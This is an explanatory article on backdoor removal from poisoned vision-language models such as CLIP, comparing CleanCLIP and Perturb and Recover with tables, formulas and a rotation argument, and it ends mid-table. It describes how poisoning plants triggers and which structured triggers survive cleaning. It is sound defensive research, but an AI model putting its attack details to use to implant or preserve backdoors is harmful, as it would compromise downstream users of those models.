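# Removing backdoors from pretrained models by perturbation and recovery, and what it costs in clean accuracy

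## Backdoors, what the defender has, and how removal is scored

A backdoor is a learned link that makes a machine-learning model give an output chosen by an attacker whenever the input contains a certain pattern. The pattern is called the trigger, and it may be a small patch in the corner of a photograph, a faint overlay or a phrase in a text. The attacker's chosen output, which may be a label, a caption or a behaviour, is called the target. Without the trigger, the model behaves as its users expect, so ordinary testing does not expose the backdoor. Backdoor removal, also called purification, cleaning, repair or mitigation, changes the model after training so that the trigger stops working and the rest of the model's behaviour survives. One family of methods first disturbs the model enough to break the link, then trains it back to its ordinary performance.

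### How a model learns a trigger

The classic demonstration is a traffic-sign detector. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) copied training photographs of American stop signs, put a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note on the sign in each copy, labelled the copies as speed-limit signs and added them to the training set. Training favours features that predict the label. In the altered copies, the yellow square always predicts "speed limit", while the stop sign's shape and colour suggest a different label. The trained network classified 90.3% of stop signs with the square as speed-limit signs. Its average accuracy on unaltered photographs was 89.3%, against 90.0% for the same network trained without the altered copies. The researchers then stuck a real Post-it note on a stop sign near their office, and the network labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

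A buyer who tests the network on held-out photographs sees only that 0.7-point gap, because none of the photographs contains the trigger. The backdoor was easier to see inside the network, at least for someone who already had the trigger. In a variant that assigned random wrong labels to triggered signs, Gu and colleagues found groups of neurons in the last convolutional layer that fired only when the trigger was present. Several removal methods are based on the hope that backdoors generally occupy separable parts of a network in this way.

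### CLIP, and a trigger that means "banana"

Much of the recent work on removal concerns CLIP, a model that links images to text. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained it at OpenAI on 400 million captioned images from the internet. It has two encoders, one for images and one for text. Each turns its input into a vector, the embedding, and scales that vector to length one, so that the inner product of two embeddings is the cosine of the angle between them: 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles. Training takes a batch of *N* image-caption pairs, computes the similarity of every image to every caption, and adjusts both encoders to raise the *N* similarities of true pairs and lower the *N*² − *N* others. With *u* for image embeddings and *v* for caption embeddings, the contrastive loss is

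$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CLIP}} = -\frac{1}{2N}\left(\sum_{j=1}^{N}\log\frac{\exp(\langle u_j, v_j\rangle/t)}{\sum_{k=1}^{N}\exp(\langle u_j, v_k\rangle/t)} + \sum_{k=1}^{N}\log\frac{\exp(\langle u_k, v_k\rangle/t)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}\exp(\langle u_j, v_k\rangle/t)}\right)$$

The first sum treats each image as a multiple-choice question with the *N* captions as answers, and the second does the same for each caption with the images as answers. The temperature *t* is learned and sets how sharply the loss separates high similarities from slightly lower ones.

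CLIP can then classify images without training on the classes, a method called zero-shot classification. The user puts each class name into a template such as "A photo of a {label}.", embeds the sentences, and assigns each image to the class whose sentence embedding is nearest to the image's embedding. The best CLIP model reached 76.2% accuracy this way on ImageNet, a standard set of photographs in 1,000 classes, without using any of its 1.28 million labelled training images.

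Nobody reads every caption in a training set of 400 million, so an attacker can tamper with some of them. *CleanCLIP* (Bansal, Singhi and colleagues, 2023) trained CLIP models on about 3 million captioned images after adding a trigger to 1,500 of them and replacing their captions with ones like "a photo of a banana". The contrastive loss pulled each altered image towards its banana caption, as it does with any image and its caption. The altered images were chosen at random and had little in common except the trigger, so the image encoder learned to map the trigger to "banana". When the trigger was added to ImageNet's validation images, the model labelled about 99% of them as bananas.

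The trigger barely changes how a photograph looks to a person, but it greatly changes the poisoned model's embedding of it. The squared distance between the embeddings of a photograph and its triggered copy averaged 1.62 in the poisoned model and 0.4 in a model trained on clean data. Since that distance equals two minus twice the cosine similarity, the similarity was about 0.2 in the poisoned model and 0.8 in the clean one. Carlini and Terzis (2021) had earlier found, in *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, that any two triggered images had a similarity of about 0.78, whereas natural images typically have 0.1. Altering some 300 of 3 million training pairs, or 0.01%, made their model classify about half of the triggered test images as the target.

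Training from scratch is expensive, so many experiments start from a pretrained model. In *Perturb and Recover*, Singh, Croce and Hein (2024) trained OpenAI's CLIP for five more passes over 400,000 image-caption pairs, 2,000 of which had a trigger in the image and a banana caption. When the trigger was a patch of random noise, the resulting model classified 99.2% of triggered ImageNet images as "banana".

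### What the defender has

The defender receives a poisoned model with all its weights and may train it further on a cleaning set that is small relative to the original training data. Singh and colleagues allow 250,000 clean image-caption pairs, 1/1600 of what OpenAI used, and Bansal and colleagues allow 100,000, or 3.3% of their smaller training set. The defender does not know the trigger or the target, and in practice may not know whether the model has a backdoor.

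Retraining from scratch is not feasible for the defender. Among the original CLIP models, the largest ResNet, an older type of image network, took 18 days to train on 592 graphics processors, or roughly 10,700 processor-days. The largest vision transformer took 12 days on 256 processors, or roughly 3,100 processor-days. Retraining would also require hundreds of millions of checked image-text pairs.

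*BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of attacks and defences for image classifiers, separates attackers who can only slip examples into the training data from those who run the training and can therefore shape the trigger and the weights together. The web-scraping scenario for CLIP involves the first, weaker kind of attacker, but someone who downloads a model from a stranger may face the second.

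Two other defences work before training and after deployment. Filtering looks for poisoned examples in the training data and discards them before training. Run-time screening checks each input for signs of a trigger without changing the model. Removal needs neither the original training data nor run-time screening, but it has to alter weights that also store useful things the model learned.

### Two scores, and why one is not enough

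Clean accuracy is the share of trigger-free test inputs that the model gets right. Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered test inputs for which the model gives the target, and a defender wants it low.

An invented test set has 1,000 photographs of fruit, 100 for each of ten kinds, and the backdoor's target is "banana". The poisoned model classifies 900 of the 1,000 correctly, so its clean accuracy is 90%. ASR is measured by adding the trigger to the 900 photographs that do not show bananas. The model classifies 891 of these as bananas, so its ASR is 99%. After backdoor removal, the model classifies 870 of the 1,000 clean photographs correctly and 45 of the 900 triggered ones as bananas, which gives a clean accuracy of 87% and an ASR of 5%. The table compares these two models with two useless ones, and its last column gives the share of triggered photographs that each model classifies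 correctly.

| Model | Clean accuracy | ASR | Triggered photographs named correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned | 90% | 99% | 1% |
| After removal | 87% | 5% | 82% |
| Guesses at random | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Always answers "apple" | 10% | 0% | 11% |

The model that always answers "apple" is the best of the four if we judge only by ASR, while the untouched poisoned model is the best if we judge only by clean accuracy. ASR alone becomes more misleading as the number of classes grows. Random guessing on ImageNet gives an ASR of 0.1%, which on its own would look like a nearly perfect removal. A claim of success therefore needs both ASR and clean accuracy, with clean accuracy reported before and after the removal.

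Wu and colleagues call the quantity in the last column robust accuracy. Robust accuracy and ASR add up to at most 100%, and the remainder is the share of triggered inputs that get a wrong label other than the target. In the invented example, that share is 13% after removal. Across their experiments, it was smallest on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, and largest on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200. They attribute this to the number of wrong labels available. Part of it must be ordinary classification error, though, since an unpoisoned network of the type they used has a clean accuracy of only 57.81% on Tiny ImageNet.

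Papers differ in how they calculate ASR. Bansal and colleagues exclude images that already show the target class, as the fruit example does, while Singh and colleagues count every triggered image. If the repaired fruit model classifies 90 of the 100 triggered bananas as bananas, its ASR is 5% by the first method and 13.5% by the second. With ImageNet's 1,000 equally frequent classes, the difference is at most a tenth of a percentage point, so the two groups' figures are comparable in this respect.

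CLIP papers often report a second pair of numbers, for retrieval, where the model has to find the right caption for an image among thousands. Singh and colleagues count a retrieval attack as successful if the target is among the model's five highest-ranked captions.

Clean accuracy is only one measure of the harm a removal does to a model. It is an average, and *Rethinking Backdoor Repair Evaluation* (Song, Song and colleagues, 2026) found that it can hide a loss of 24 points or more on a single class.

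Measuring ASR requires the trigger, which researchers have because they planted it. A real defender doesn't have the trigger, so they can measure clean accuracy but must rely on experiments with other triggers to estimate how far ASR has fallen. A method that needs retuning for each attack is therefore of little use, since the defender can't measure ASR while tuning it.

### The attacks that recur

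A handful of attacks serve as the usual tests.

- BadNets, the attack on traffic signs described above, puts a small patch on one part of the image.
- Blended, which Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, introduced, mixes a faint pattern into the whole image, for instance one part random noise to four parts photograph.
- WaNet, from Nguyen and Tran (2021), in *WaNet*, adds no pattern and instead bends the image slightly and smoothly, which people seldom notice.
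- Input-Aware, from *Input-Aware Dynamic Backdoor Attack* (2020), uses a second network to draw a different trigger for each image, and a trigger drawn for one image should not work on another.
- BadCLIP, from Liang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *BadCLIP*, optimises its trigger against the CLIP model under attack, so that triggered images resemble the target in embedding space and the poisoning changes the weights only subtly.

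Some backdoors are harder to remove than others. In the experiments of Wu and colleagues, most defences easily removed BadNets, but most failed against Blended, an attack from the same year, on all four datasets. So a low ASR on BadNets alone is weak evidence that a removal method works.

### Perturb, then recover

A perturbation here is a deliberate change to the model's weights, inputs or internal features, meant to break or expose the backdoor. Recovery is training that restores ordinary performance, either during the perturbation or after it. The cleaning set has many examples from which the model can relearn ordinary images, but none that pairs the trigger with the target. Recovery should therefore rebuild the ordinary performance that the perturbation destroys without rebuilding the backdoor.

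That argument holds only if the perturbation is the right size. If it is too weak, the link survives, and recovery does not train the model to remove it because clean examples never activate it. If it is too strong, a few hundred thousand examples are not enough to repair the damage, and clean accuracy falls.

Methods differ in what they perturb. Some perturb the weights, either by moving all of them away from their poisoned values or by perturbing individual neurons to find and disable those that carry the backdoor. Others perturb the inputs, searching for small changes to an image that mislead the model much as a trigger would and training the model to ignore them. A third group perturbs the internal features, the vectors passed between layers, or inserts a small extra layer that suppresses the part of them the trigger depends on. These categories overlap. For example, PAR (Perturb and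 Recover), the method of Singh and colleagues for CLIP, changes the weights to push the embeddings away from those of the poisoned model, and uses the embeddings to set the size of the change.

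## Why further training on clean data can leave a backdoor in place

The simplest way to remove a backdoor is to keep training the poisoned model on clean data. This often fails, for two reasons. The model already performs well on clean data, so its loss is low and the gradients are small. Clean inputs also lack the trigger, so those gradients carry almost no information about how the model responds to triggered inputs.

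### A backdoor in two weights

Suppose a classifier with two weights has to decide whether a photograph shows a banana. The first feature, *x*₁, is 1 for a banana and −1 for anything else. The second, *x*₂, is 1 if the trigger is present and 0 if not. The model computes a score *s* = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ and gives "banana" the probability 1/(1 + e^(−*s*)). After poisoning, *w*₁ = 4 and *w*₂ = 10. An apple without the trigger has a score of −4, so the model gives "banana" a probability of 1.8%. Adding the trigger raises the score to 6 and the probability to 99.8%.

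Now train this model on clean photographs. With *y* = 1 for a banana and *y* = −1 otherwise, the usual loss is log(1 + e^(−*ys*)), and its gradients are

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial w_1} = -\frac{y\,x_1}{1+e^{ys}}, \qquad \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial w_2} = -\frac{y\,x_2}{1+e^{ys}}$$

Every clean photograph has *x*₂ = 0, so the gradient for *w*₂ is zero and *w*₂ stays at 10 however long training lasts. The gradient for *w*₁ starts at −0.018. At a learning rate of 0.1, the first step raises *w*₁ by 0.0018, and later steps raise it by less. The trigger stops working on apples only when *w*₁ passes 10, which takes about 220,000 steps.

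By contrast, a photograph of an apple with the trigger and the correct label has a loss of 6.0, and its gradient on *w*₂ is 0.998. About 35 steps on such photographs bring the triggered score down to zero. But the defender can't make these photographs without knowing the trigger.

Weight decay shrinks every weight slightly at each step, including *w*₂, but far too slowly to remove the backdoor. At the highest learning rate and the decay setting that Singh and colleagues use to clean CLIP with PAR, each step shrinks a weight by about three billionths of its value.

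In real networks, the same neurons respond to both triggers and ordinary image content, so clean training disturbs the backdoor somewhat. The size of this effect has to be measured experimentally.

### Between the poisoned weights and the fine-tuned ones

Wei, Liu and Zha (2025), in *Backdoor Mitigation by Distance-Driven Detoxification*, looked at what plain fine-tuning does to image classifiers. They took networks poisoned by four attacks: BadNets, WaNet, Input-Aware and SSBA, which also varies its trigger from image to image. They fine-tuned each network on all the clean data available, so that a shortage of data could not explain a failure. Then they drew a straight line through weight space from the poisoned weights to the fine-tuned ones and continued it for the same distance again:

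$$\theta_t = \theta_{\text{init}} + t\,(\theta_{\text{ft}} - \theta_{\text{init}}), \qquad 0 \le t \le 2$$

The clean loss and the backdoor loss were measured at each point on the line. The backdoor loss is low when the model gives the target on triggered inputs, so a successful removal would raise it while lowering the clean loss. Between *t* = 0 and *t* = 1, the clean loss fell steadily, but the backdoor loss stayed flat for every attack except BadNets, so fine-tuning had left those backdoors working.

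When the weights were moved past the point where fine-tuning stopped (*t* > 1), the backdoor loss rose substantially and the attack success rate (ASR) dropped, while the clean loss rose only slightly. Fine-tuning had therefore moved the weights in a useful direction but stopped too early, because going further would not have reduced the clean loss. Wei and colleagues based their removal method, D3, on this observation.

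Wei and colleagues also offer a rough mathematical explanation. If the poisoned weights sit at a minimum of the backdoor loss, the gradient of that loss is zero there, and for small moves the loss grows with the square of the distance. This explains why short moves achieve little. It explains long moves less well, because a purely quadratic curve would rise only four times as much by *t* = 2 as by *t* = 1, and the rise by *t* = 1 was close to nothing. They present the approximation as a local guide and leave a rigorous analysis to later work.

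CLIP models behave similarly. Bansal and colleagues fine-tuned their poisoned models for ten passes over 100,000 clean image-text pairs with the ordinary contrastive loss, and the attack success rate stayed at 98% or more for three attacks out of four. In slides for a talk on the work, Bansal, Singhi and colleagues report that the squared distance between the embeddings of photographs and those of their triggered copies fell only from 1.62 to 1.58.

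### CleanCLIP

CleanCLIP, the method that Bansal and colleagues proposed instead, adds a second loss. A backdoor in CLIP links something in an image to something in a text, so they reasoned that training each encoder by itself, without reference to the other, should weaken the link. For each image in a batch they make an altered copy with AutoAugment, a collection of strong image distortions, and for each caption they make an altered copy by editing a few words. Training then pulls each original towards its own copy and pushes it away from the copies of the others. With *ũ* and *ṽ* for the embeddings of the altered images and captions, the self-supervised loss is

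$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SS}} = -\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\left(\log\frac{\exp(\langle u_j, \tilde u_j\rangle/t)}{\sum_{k=1}^{N}\exp(\langle u_j, \tilde u_k\rangle/t)} + \log\frac{\exp(\langle v_j, \tilde v_j\rangle/t)}{\sum_{k=1}^{N}\exp(\langle v_j, \tilde v_k\rangle/t)}\right)$$

and the full objective is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CleanCLIP}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{CLIP}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{SS}}$$

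with *λ* = 1 by default. The table gives their results on ImageNet, with ASR first and clean accuracy second, both in percent. The label-consistent attack in the last column adds the trigger only to images whose captions already mention bananas and leaves the captions alone.

| Loss used for fine-tuning | BadNets | Blended | WaNet | Label-consistent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (poisoned model) | 99.9 / 19.1 | 99.5 / 18.3 | 99.2 / 18.8 | 83.6 / 19.3 |
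| Contrastive only | 99.8 / 18.5 | 99.0 / 17.8 | 98.0 / 17.9 | 70.1 / 18.4 |
| Self-supervised only | 0.9 / 13.1 | 0.5 / 11.1 | 0.0 / 12.8 | 0.9 / 13.4 |
| Both (CleanCLIP) | 10.5 / 18.1 | 9.8 / 18.1 | 0.1 / 18.7 | 11.1 / 19.0 |

The self-supervised loss removes the backdoor but damages the match between images and captions, which the contrastive loss repairs. Together they cut the attack success rate to about a tenth or less and lower clean accuracy by at most one point. The squared distance between photographs and their triggered copies fell to 0.57, close to the 0.4 of a model trained on clean data.

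CleanCLIP also does better against weaker poisoning. When Bansal and colleagues put 1,500 BadNets examples among 3 million pairs, CleanCLIP with *λ* = 8 left an ASR of 7.7%, compared with 2.4% when they put in 75. With 1,500 examples among 500,000 pairs, the ASR was 14%.

The choice of cleaning set had a less predictable effect. When Bansal and colleagues took the 100,000 pairs from MSCOCO, a set of captioned photographs, the attack success rate was 29% for BadNets and zero for Blended. With pairs from SBU Captions, it was 2.5% for BadNets and 20% for Blended, so a defender who didn't know the trigger could not have told which set to use.

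### Triggers that survive augmentation

The self-supervised loss compares an image with a distorted copy, and the two-weight example suggests that it should help when the distortion happens to resemble the trigger. The poisoned model then moves the copy towards "banana", far from the original, and the loss produces a strong gradient against the trigger. If no distortion resembles the trigger, the loss provides no more signal against it than clean data does.

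Singh and colleagues tested this by replacing the random noise in the standard triggers with simple shapes: thin coloured stripes, low-contrast triangles or the word "Watermarked". They poisoned OpenAI's CLIP with each trigger, then ran CleanCLIP on 250,000 clean pairs. The table gives ASR in percent for two image encoders, the ResNet-50 and the vision transformer ViT-B/32.

| Trigger | ResNet-50, poisoned | ResNet-50, after CleanCLIP | ViT-B/32, poisoned | ViT-B/32, after CleanCLIP |
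|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch of noise (BadNets) | 99.2 | 14.5 | 89.9 | 6.4 |
| Patch of stripes | 99.8 | 62.3 | 99.1 | 86.8 |
| Overlay of noise (Blended) | 99.4 | 19.5 | 50.9 | 0.1 |
| Overlay of stripes | 95.6 | 61.8 | 99.8 | 15.2 |
| Overlay of triangles | 85.7 | 48.7 | 99.7 | 91.4 |
| Overlay of text | 95.6 | 42.4 | 99.8 | 62.9 |

On the ResNet-50, every structured trigger kept an attack success rate above 40%, while the noise triggers fell below 20%. Clean accuracy dropped from about 57% to 53% in all cases. The transformer showed the same gap, except that CleanCLIP reduced the striped overlay's success rate to 15.2%. The triangles survived almost intact on the transformer, although they had been easier to remove than the stripes on the ResNet-50. How well a trigger survives therefore depends on both its shape and the encoder.

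Singh and colleagues think CleanCLIP removes noise triggers easily because its augmentations already include something like random noise. To test this, they added stripes to the augmentations. On the ResNet-50, the ASR of the striped overlay fell from 61.8% to 0.1%, and clean accuracy stayed at 53%. The ASR of the text overlay fell only from 42.4% to 34.6%. So CleanCLIP can remove a structured trigger if the defender guesses its pattern, but the guess helps little against a different pattern, and no list of augmentations will cover every pattern an attacker could choose.

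More distortion can also make an image's caption false. Mirroring or recolouring an image usually leaves a classifier's label correct, but either change would make the caption "a red car to the left of a tree" wrong. Singh and colleagues warn that training CLIP on such mismatched pairs can harm its ordinary performance.

Singh and colleagues also tried RoCLIP, which uses the same augmentations but was designed for training from scratch on data that may be poisoned. At regular intervals, RoCLIP pairs each image with the most similar caption from a large, changing pool instead of its own caption, so triggered images are paired with their banana captions less often. After RoCLIP training, the ASR was 1.5% for the noise overlay, 59.1% for the text overlay and 82.0% for the striped patch, and clean accuracy fell to 47 or 48%. These figures are not strictly comparable with CleanCLIP's, because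 Singh and colleagues started RoCLIP from a pretrained CLIP and trained it on 400,000 pairs that still contained the 2,000 poisoned ones. They therefore measured something closer to resistance to poisoning than to backdoor removal.

*CleanerCLIP* (Xun, Liang and colleagues, 2024) argues that ordinary triggers make triggered images form their own cluster in embedding space, which CleanCLIP can break up. The BadCLIP attack instead moves triggered images into the region where real bananas already lie, so strengthening the model's clean features leaves them there. *Neural Antidote* (Kong, Fang and colleagues, 2025) likewise says that fine-tuning the whole model gives only marginal resistance to the latest attacks and often lowers clean accuracy, particularly when data are scarce. Both papers introduce competing methods, and the performance of the baseline they criticise depends heavily on its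 settings. With the BadCLIP paper's settings, CleanCLIP left an attack success rate of 89.6%. Singh and colleagues retuned it and got 40.1%, at nearly the same clean accuracy.

### The added loss or the distance travelled

Singh and colleagues raised *λ*, the weight on the self-supervised loss, as far as 1000 on the ResNet-50 with the striped patch. ASR stayed roughly constant, even at weights that hurt clean accuracy, which suggests that this loss isn't what removes the backdoor. Changing the training schedule had a much larger effect. The poisoned model started with an ASR of 99.8% and a clean accuracy of 57.6%, and the runs ended as follows.

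| Learning rate | Passes over the data | Batch size | ASR | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 10⁻⁵ | 5 | 256 | 89.1% | 55.5% |
| 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 5 | 256 | 62.3% | 53.0% |
| 3 × 10⁻⁵ | 5 | 256 | 16.8% | 49.8% |
| 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 5 | 512 | 79.3% | 54.6% |
| 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 10 | 256 | 33.0% | 49.7% |

Singh and colleagues conclude that CleanCLIP removes backdoors by moving the weights away from their poisoned values, in whatever direction, and not through its added loss. The two experiments separate these explanations fairly well. AdamW, CleanCLIP's default optimiser, rescales its updates so that multiplying a loss by 1000 does not make the steps longer. A large *λ* therefore mainly changes the direction of training, while a higher learning rate mainly changes how far the weights move. For the striped patch, only the higher learning rate made much difference.

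This conclusion favors PAR, the rival method from Singh and colleagues, which controls how far the model moves, but it is too strong as a claim about CleanCLIP in general. Bansal and colleagues kept the learning rate fixed and reduced the ASR of the noise overlay from 99.0% to 9.8% by adding the self-supervised loss. When they raised *λ* from 0.5 to 8, ASR fell further at every step, with little change in clean accuracy. The experiment with striped augmentations also shows that distance isn't the only factor, because changing the augmentations alone removed the backdoor. The added loss works on triggers that resemble the augmentations. Removing backdoors with other triggers requires moving the model further, which lowers clean accuracy.

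Distance does not fully explain the results for the striped patch either. The ten-pass run took twice as many steps as the run at 3 × 10⁻⁵, each about two-thirds as long, so its weights could have moved a third further. It ended with the same clean accuracy and twice the ASR. Singh and colleagues do not report how far the weights moved in these runs, so it is unclear from the sweep whether the longer run's steps partly cancelled out or went in a less useful direction.

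Clean training can also work when the data are labelled. Bansal and colleagues fine-tuned only the image encoder, as an ordinary classifier, on 50,000 labelled ImageNet photographs. The attack success rate fell to zero for three attacks and to 0.17% for the label-consistent one. Their learning rate was 1 × 10⁻⁴, ten times the one they used for CleanCLIP, which fits the distance explanation, but the loss and the data also differed. The resulting ImageNet classifier had about 41% accuracy, and a defender who needs CLIP to match images with text would have to check whether it still could.

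### Backdoors learned under a stronger objective

CleanCLIP's success also depends on how the model was pre-trained. In *Effective Backdoor Mitigation in Vision-Language Models Depends on the Pre-Training Objective*, Verma, Bhatt and colleagues (2025) trained CLIP models with a ResNet-50 encoder from scratch on sets of 3 million and 6 million captioned images. In each set, 0.05% of the images carried a patch of noise and a banana caption. They trained half of the models with the contrastive loss alone and half with the contrastive and self-supervised losses together, which usually gives better zero-shot accuracy. They then compared models with similar clean accuracy, all of which had an attack success rate above 99%.

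They then ran CleanCLIP for 20 passes over 100,000 clean pairs and repeated this at up to 14 learning rates. They measured every model after every pass and kept the most accurate one with an ASR of 5% or less.

| Pretraining loss | Training pairs | Clean accuracy before | Clean accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | 3 million | 16.00% | 16.49% |
| Contrastive and self-supervised | 3 million | 17.04% | 14.16% |
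| Contrastive | 6 million | 23.76% | 24.04% |
| Contrastive and self-supervised | 6 million | 23.86% | 13.05% |

Removal cost the contrastive models nothing. For the model trained with both losses on 6 million pairs, it cost 45% of the original accuracy.

The gradient argument may explain this. Pretraining had already minimised the self-supervised loss for models in the second group, with the backdoor in place. When CleanCLIP applies that loss again, it is already low, like the clean loss in plain fine-tuning, so its gradients are small and change the weights little. Bansal and colleagues had seen part of this earlier, when they pretrained on poisoned data with both losses and three of their four attacks still reached an ASR of about 88% or more.

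Verma and colleagues also fine-tuned with the contrastive loss alone over a range of learning rates, which lowered the attack success rate only where clean accuracy fell sharply. On models pretrained with the contrastive loss, CleanCLIP's combined loss lowered the attack success rate without that fall. For a noise patch, then, the added loss allows removal with a much smaller drop in clean accuracy than moving the weights further does on its own.

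These models are weak by current standards, and the two groups differed in batch size as well as in loss, so Verma and colleagues also poisoned OpenAI's pretrained CLIP, which kept a clean accuracy of about 60%. CleanCLIP lowered that accuracy by about 10 percentage points (17% of the original) when they had inserted the backdoor with the contrastive loss, and by about 20 points (33%) when they had used both losses. A real defender would probably lose more, because Verma and colleagues used the trigger to test the cleaned models and chose the most accurate one that passed.

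## Perturb and Recover: pushing CLIP's embeddings away from the poisoned model

With CleanCLIP, the defender controls how far the model moves from its poisoned state only indirectly, mainly through the learning rate. Perturb and Recover (PAR) includes that distance in the loss. It pushes the embeddings of ordinary images and captions away from those the poisoned model produced, while training the model to match images with captions, and it doesn't try to guess the trigger. Singh and colleagues released PAR as a preprint in December 2024 and published it in the Findings track of CVPR, a computer-vision conference, in 2026.

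### The loss

The defender keeps a frozen copy of the poisoned model and trains a second copy. Both copies embed each batch of *N* clean image-caption pairs. As before, *u* and *v* are the image and caption embeddings of the model in training, and *u*ᴾ and *v*ᴾ are those of the frozen copy. The mean squared distances between old and new embeddings are

$$S_{\text{img}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\lVert u_j - u_j^{P}\rVert^2, \qquad S_{\text{txt}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\lVert v_j - v_j^{P}\rVert^2$$

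PAR subtracts these distances from the ordinary contrastive loss, but only while they are below a threshold *τ*:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{PERT}} = \frac{1}{2}\Big(\mathbb{1}[S_{\text{img}}\le\tau]\,S_{\text{img}} + \mathbb{1}[S_{\text{txt}}\le\tau]\,S_{\text{txt}}\Big), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{PAR}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{CLIP}} - \mathcal{L}_{\text{PERT}}$$

The symbol 𝟙[·] equals 1 when the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. Because of the minus sign, training lowers the loss by increasing the distances. Once an encoder's mean distance exceeds *τ*, its term becomes zero, and when both terms are zero, only the contrastive loss remains.

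All embeddings have length one, so the squared distance between two of them is 2 minus twice their cosine similarity, and it can't exceed 4. The default threshold of 2.15 therefore corresponds to a mean cosine of (2 − 2.15)/2 = −0.075, or an angle of about 94°. Carlini and Terzis found that two natural images typically have a similarity of 0.1 in their CLIP model. At PAR's threshold, then, a photograph's new embedding is on average less similar to its old one than the embeddings of two unrelated photographs usually are to each other.

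The formula also implies that the perturbation term has no effect at the start. The gradient of the squared distance with respect to *u* is proportional to *u* − *u*ᴾ, which is zero as long as the two copies give the same embedding. The contrastive loss therefore has to first separate the embeddings, and the perturbation term then pushes them further apart.

### Schedule, augmentations and cost

Singh and colleagues train for ten passes over 250,000 pairs. The learning rate starts at 3 × 10⁻⁵, falls linearly to 3 × 10⁻⁶ over the first five passes, and then follows a cosine curve down to 10⁻⁹. The high early rate moves the model away from its poisoned state, and the low later rate lets it settle. With 2,048 pairs per batch, the run takes about 1,200 steps.

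PAR uses two mild augmentations, each applied to an image with probability 0.5. One adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.2, and the other, CutOut, blanks out a patch covering 0.5% to 1% of the image. Neither changes the colours, positions or objects that a caption is likely to mention.

If one forward and backward pass through both encoders counts as one unit of computation, PAR needs 1.5 units per batch because the frozen copy adds a forward pass. CleanCLIP also needs 1.5 because it has to embed the augmented copies. A full PAR run takes about twice as much computation as a full CleanCLIP run, since Singh and colleagues run PAR for ten passes over the data and CleanCLIP for five. Their conclusion that the two methods need equal computation holds for a single pass over the data. They estimate that training CLIP from scratch takes two to three orders of magnitude more computation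 than either method.

### What happens during training

Singh and colleagues measured a ResNet-50 with the text-overlay backdoor every 25 steps while PAR cleaned it. At first the contrastive loss rose quickly, because moving all the embeddings spoiled the match between images and captions. The attack success rate (ASR) fell over the same steps. When the distances reached the threshold, the contrastive loss came down, and ASR kept falling.

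Perturbation and recovery therefore overlap. Batches differ, so a batch's mean distance sometimes drops back below *τ* late in training, which switches the perturbation term on again and pushes the model away from the poisoned one. This stops recovery from leading straight back to it, which would otherwise be an easy way to lower the contrastive loss.

In two-dimensional maps of the poisoned model's embeddings, photographs and their triggered copies formed separate clusters. CleanCLIP mixed these clusters slightly, and PAR mixed them much more evenly. Such maps distort distances, so they are more useful for illustrating the fall in ASR than for explaining it.

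### A rotation that satisfies the loss and keeps the backdoor

Singh and colleagues assume that a large enough perturbation destroys the link between trigger and target. Their loss doesn't guarantee this, as a small example shows.

Suppose the embeddings are two-dimensional unit vectors, so each can be described by an angle. The caption "apple" is at 0° and the caption "banana" is at 90°. A photograph of an apple is at 10°, but adding the trigger moves it to 80°, so the poisoned model classifies it as a banana. If all four embeddings rotate by 94.3°, the captions move to 94.3° and 184.3°, and the photographs move to 104.3° and 174.3°. Each new embedding has a cosine of −0.075 with its old one and a squared distance of 2.15 from it, which meets PAR's target. But the triggered photograph is still 10° from "banana" and 80° from "apple".

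The same holds in any number of dimensions. If *Q* is a rotation matrix, then

$$\langle Qu, Qv\rangle = \langle u, v\rangle$$

for every image and caption. The contrastive loss, zero-shot classification and retrieval all depend only on these inner products. A model that rotates both encoders' embeddings by the same *Q* therefore has the same contrastive loss, the same clean accuracy and the same ASR as the poisoned model. CLIP could represent such a rotation exactly, because each encoder ends in a linear layer that *Q* can multiply. A matrix that turns each successive pair of coordinates by 94.3° would bring both distances to the threshold. Reversing the sign of every embedding would take them to the maximum of 4.

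This argument follows from the formula and does not appear in the paper. It means PAR's objective can't distinguish a cleaned model from a rotated poisoned one with the same contrastive loss. Whether PAR removes backdoors depends on which solution training finds, and this can only be determined by experiment.

The training curves are evidence against a pure rotation, because the contrastive loss rose sharply and would have stayed constant if both encoders had rotated together. The encoders could plausibly have moved differently, since the perturbation term pushes each one separately and only the contrastive loss links them. Part of the distance could still come from a shared rotation, which would not affect the backdoor. One could check by finding the single rotation that best maps the old embeddings onto the new ones and measuring the remaining distance. Singh and colleagues report only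 the total distance, so their threshold reflects how far the embeddings moved but not how much their relations to each other changed.

### Results against CleanCLIP

Singh and colleagues chose *τ* on a ResNet-50 with the striped-patch backdoor, taking the value at which PAR's clean accuracy matched CleanCLIP's. They then used the same value for the other triggers and for the vision transformer ViT-B/32. This makes the comparison fairly well controlled, because a lower ASR at the same accuracy can't come from doing more damage to the model. The table gives ASR and then clean accuracy on ImageNet, both in percent.

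| Trigger | ResNet-50, CleanCLIP | ResNet-50, PAR | ViT-B/32, CleanCLIP | ViT-B/32, PAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch of noise (BadNets) | 14.5 / 53.0 | 6.3 / 53.3 | 6.4 / 55.1 | 0.1 / 55.5 |
| Patch of stripes | 62.3 / 53.0 | 42.4 / 53.0 | 86.8 / 54.7 | 50.1 / 54.4 |
| Overlay of noise (Blended) | 19.5 / 53.4 | 0.0 / 53.6 | 0.1 / 55.0 | 0.0 / 55.5 |
| Overlay of stripes | 61.8 / 53.1 | 0.1 / 53.5 | 15.2 / 55.0 | 0.1 / 54.6 |
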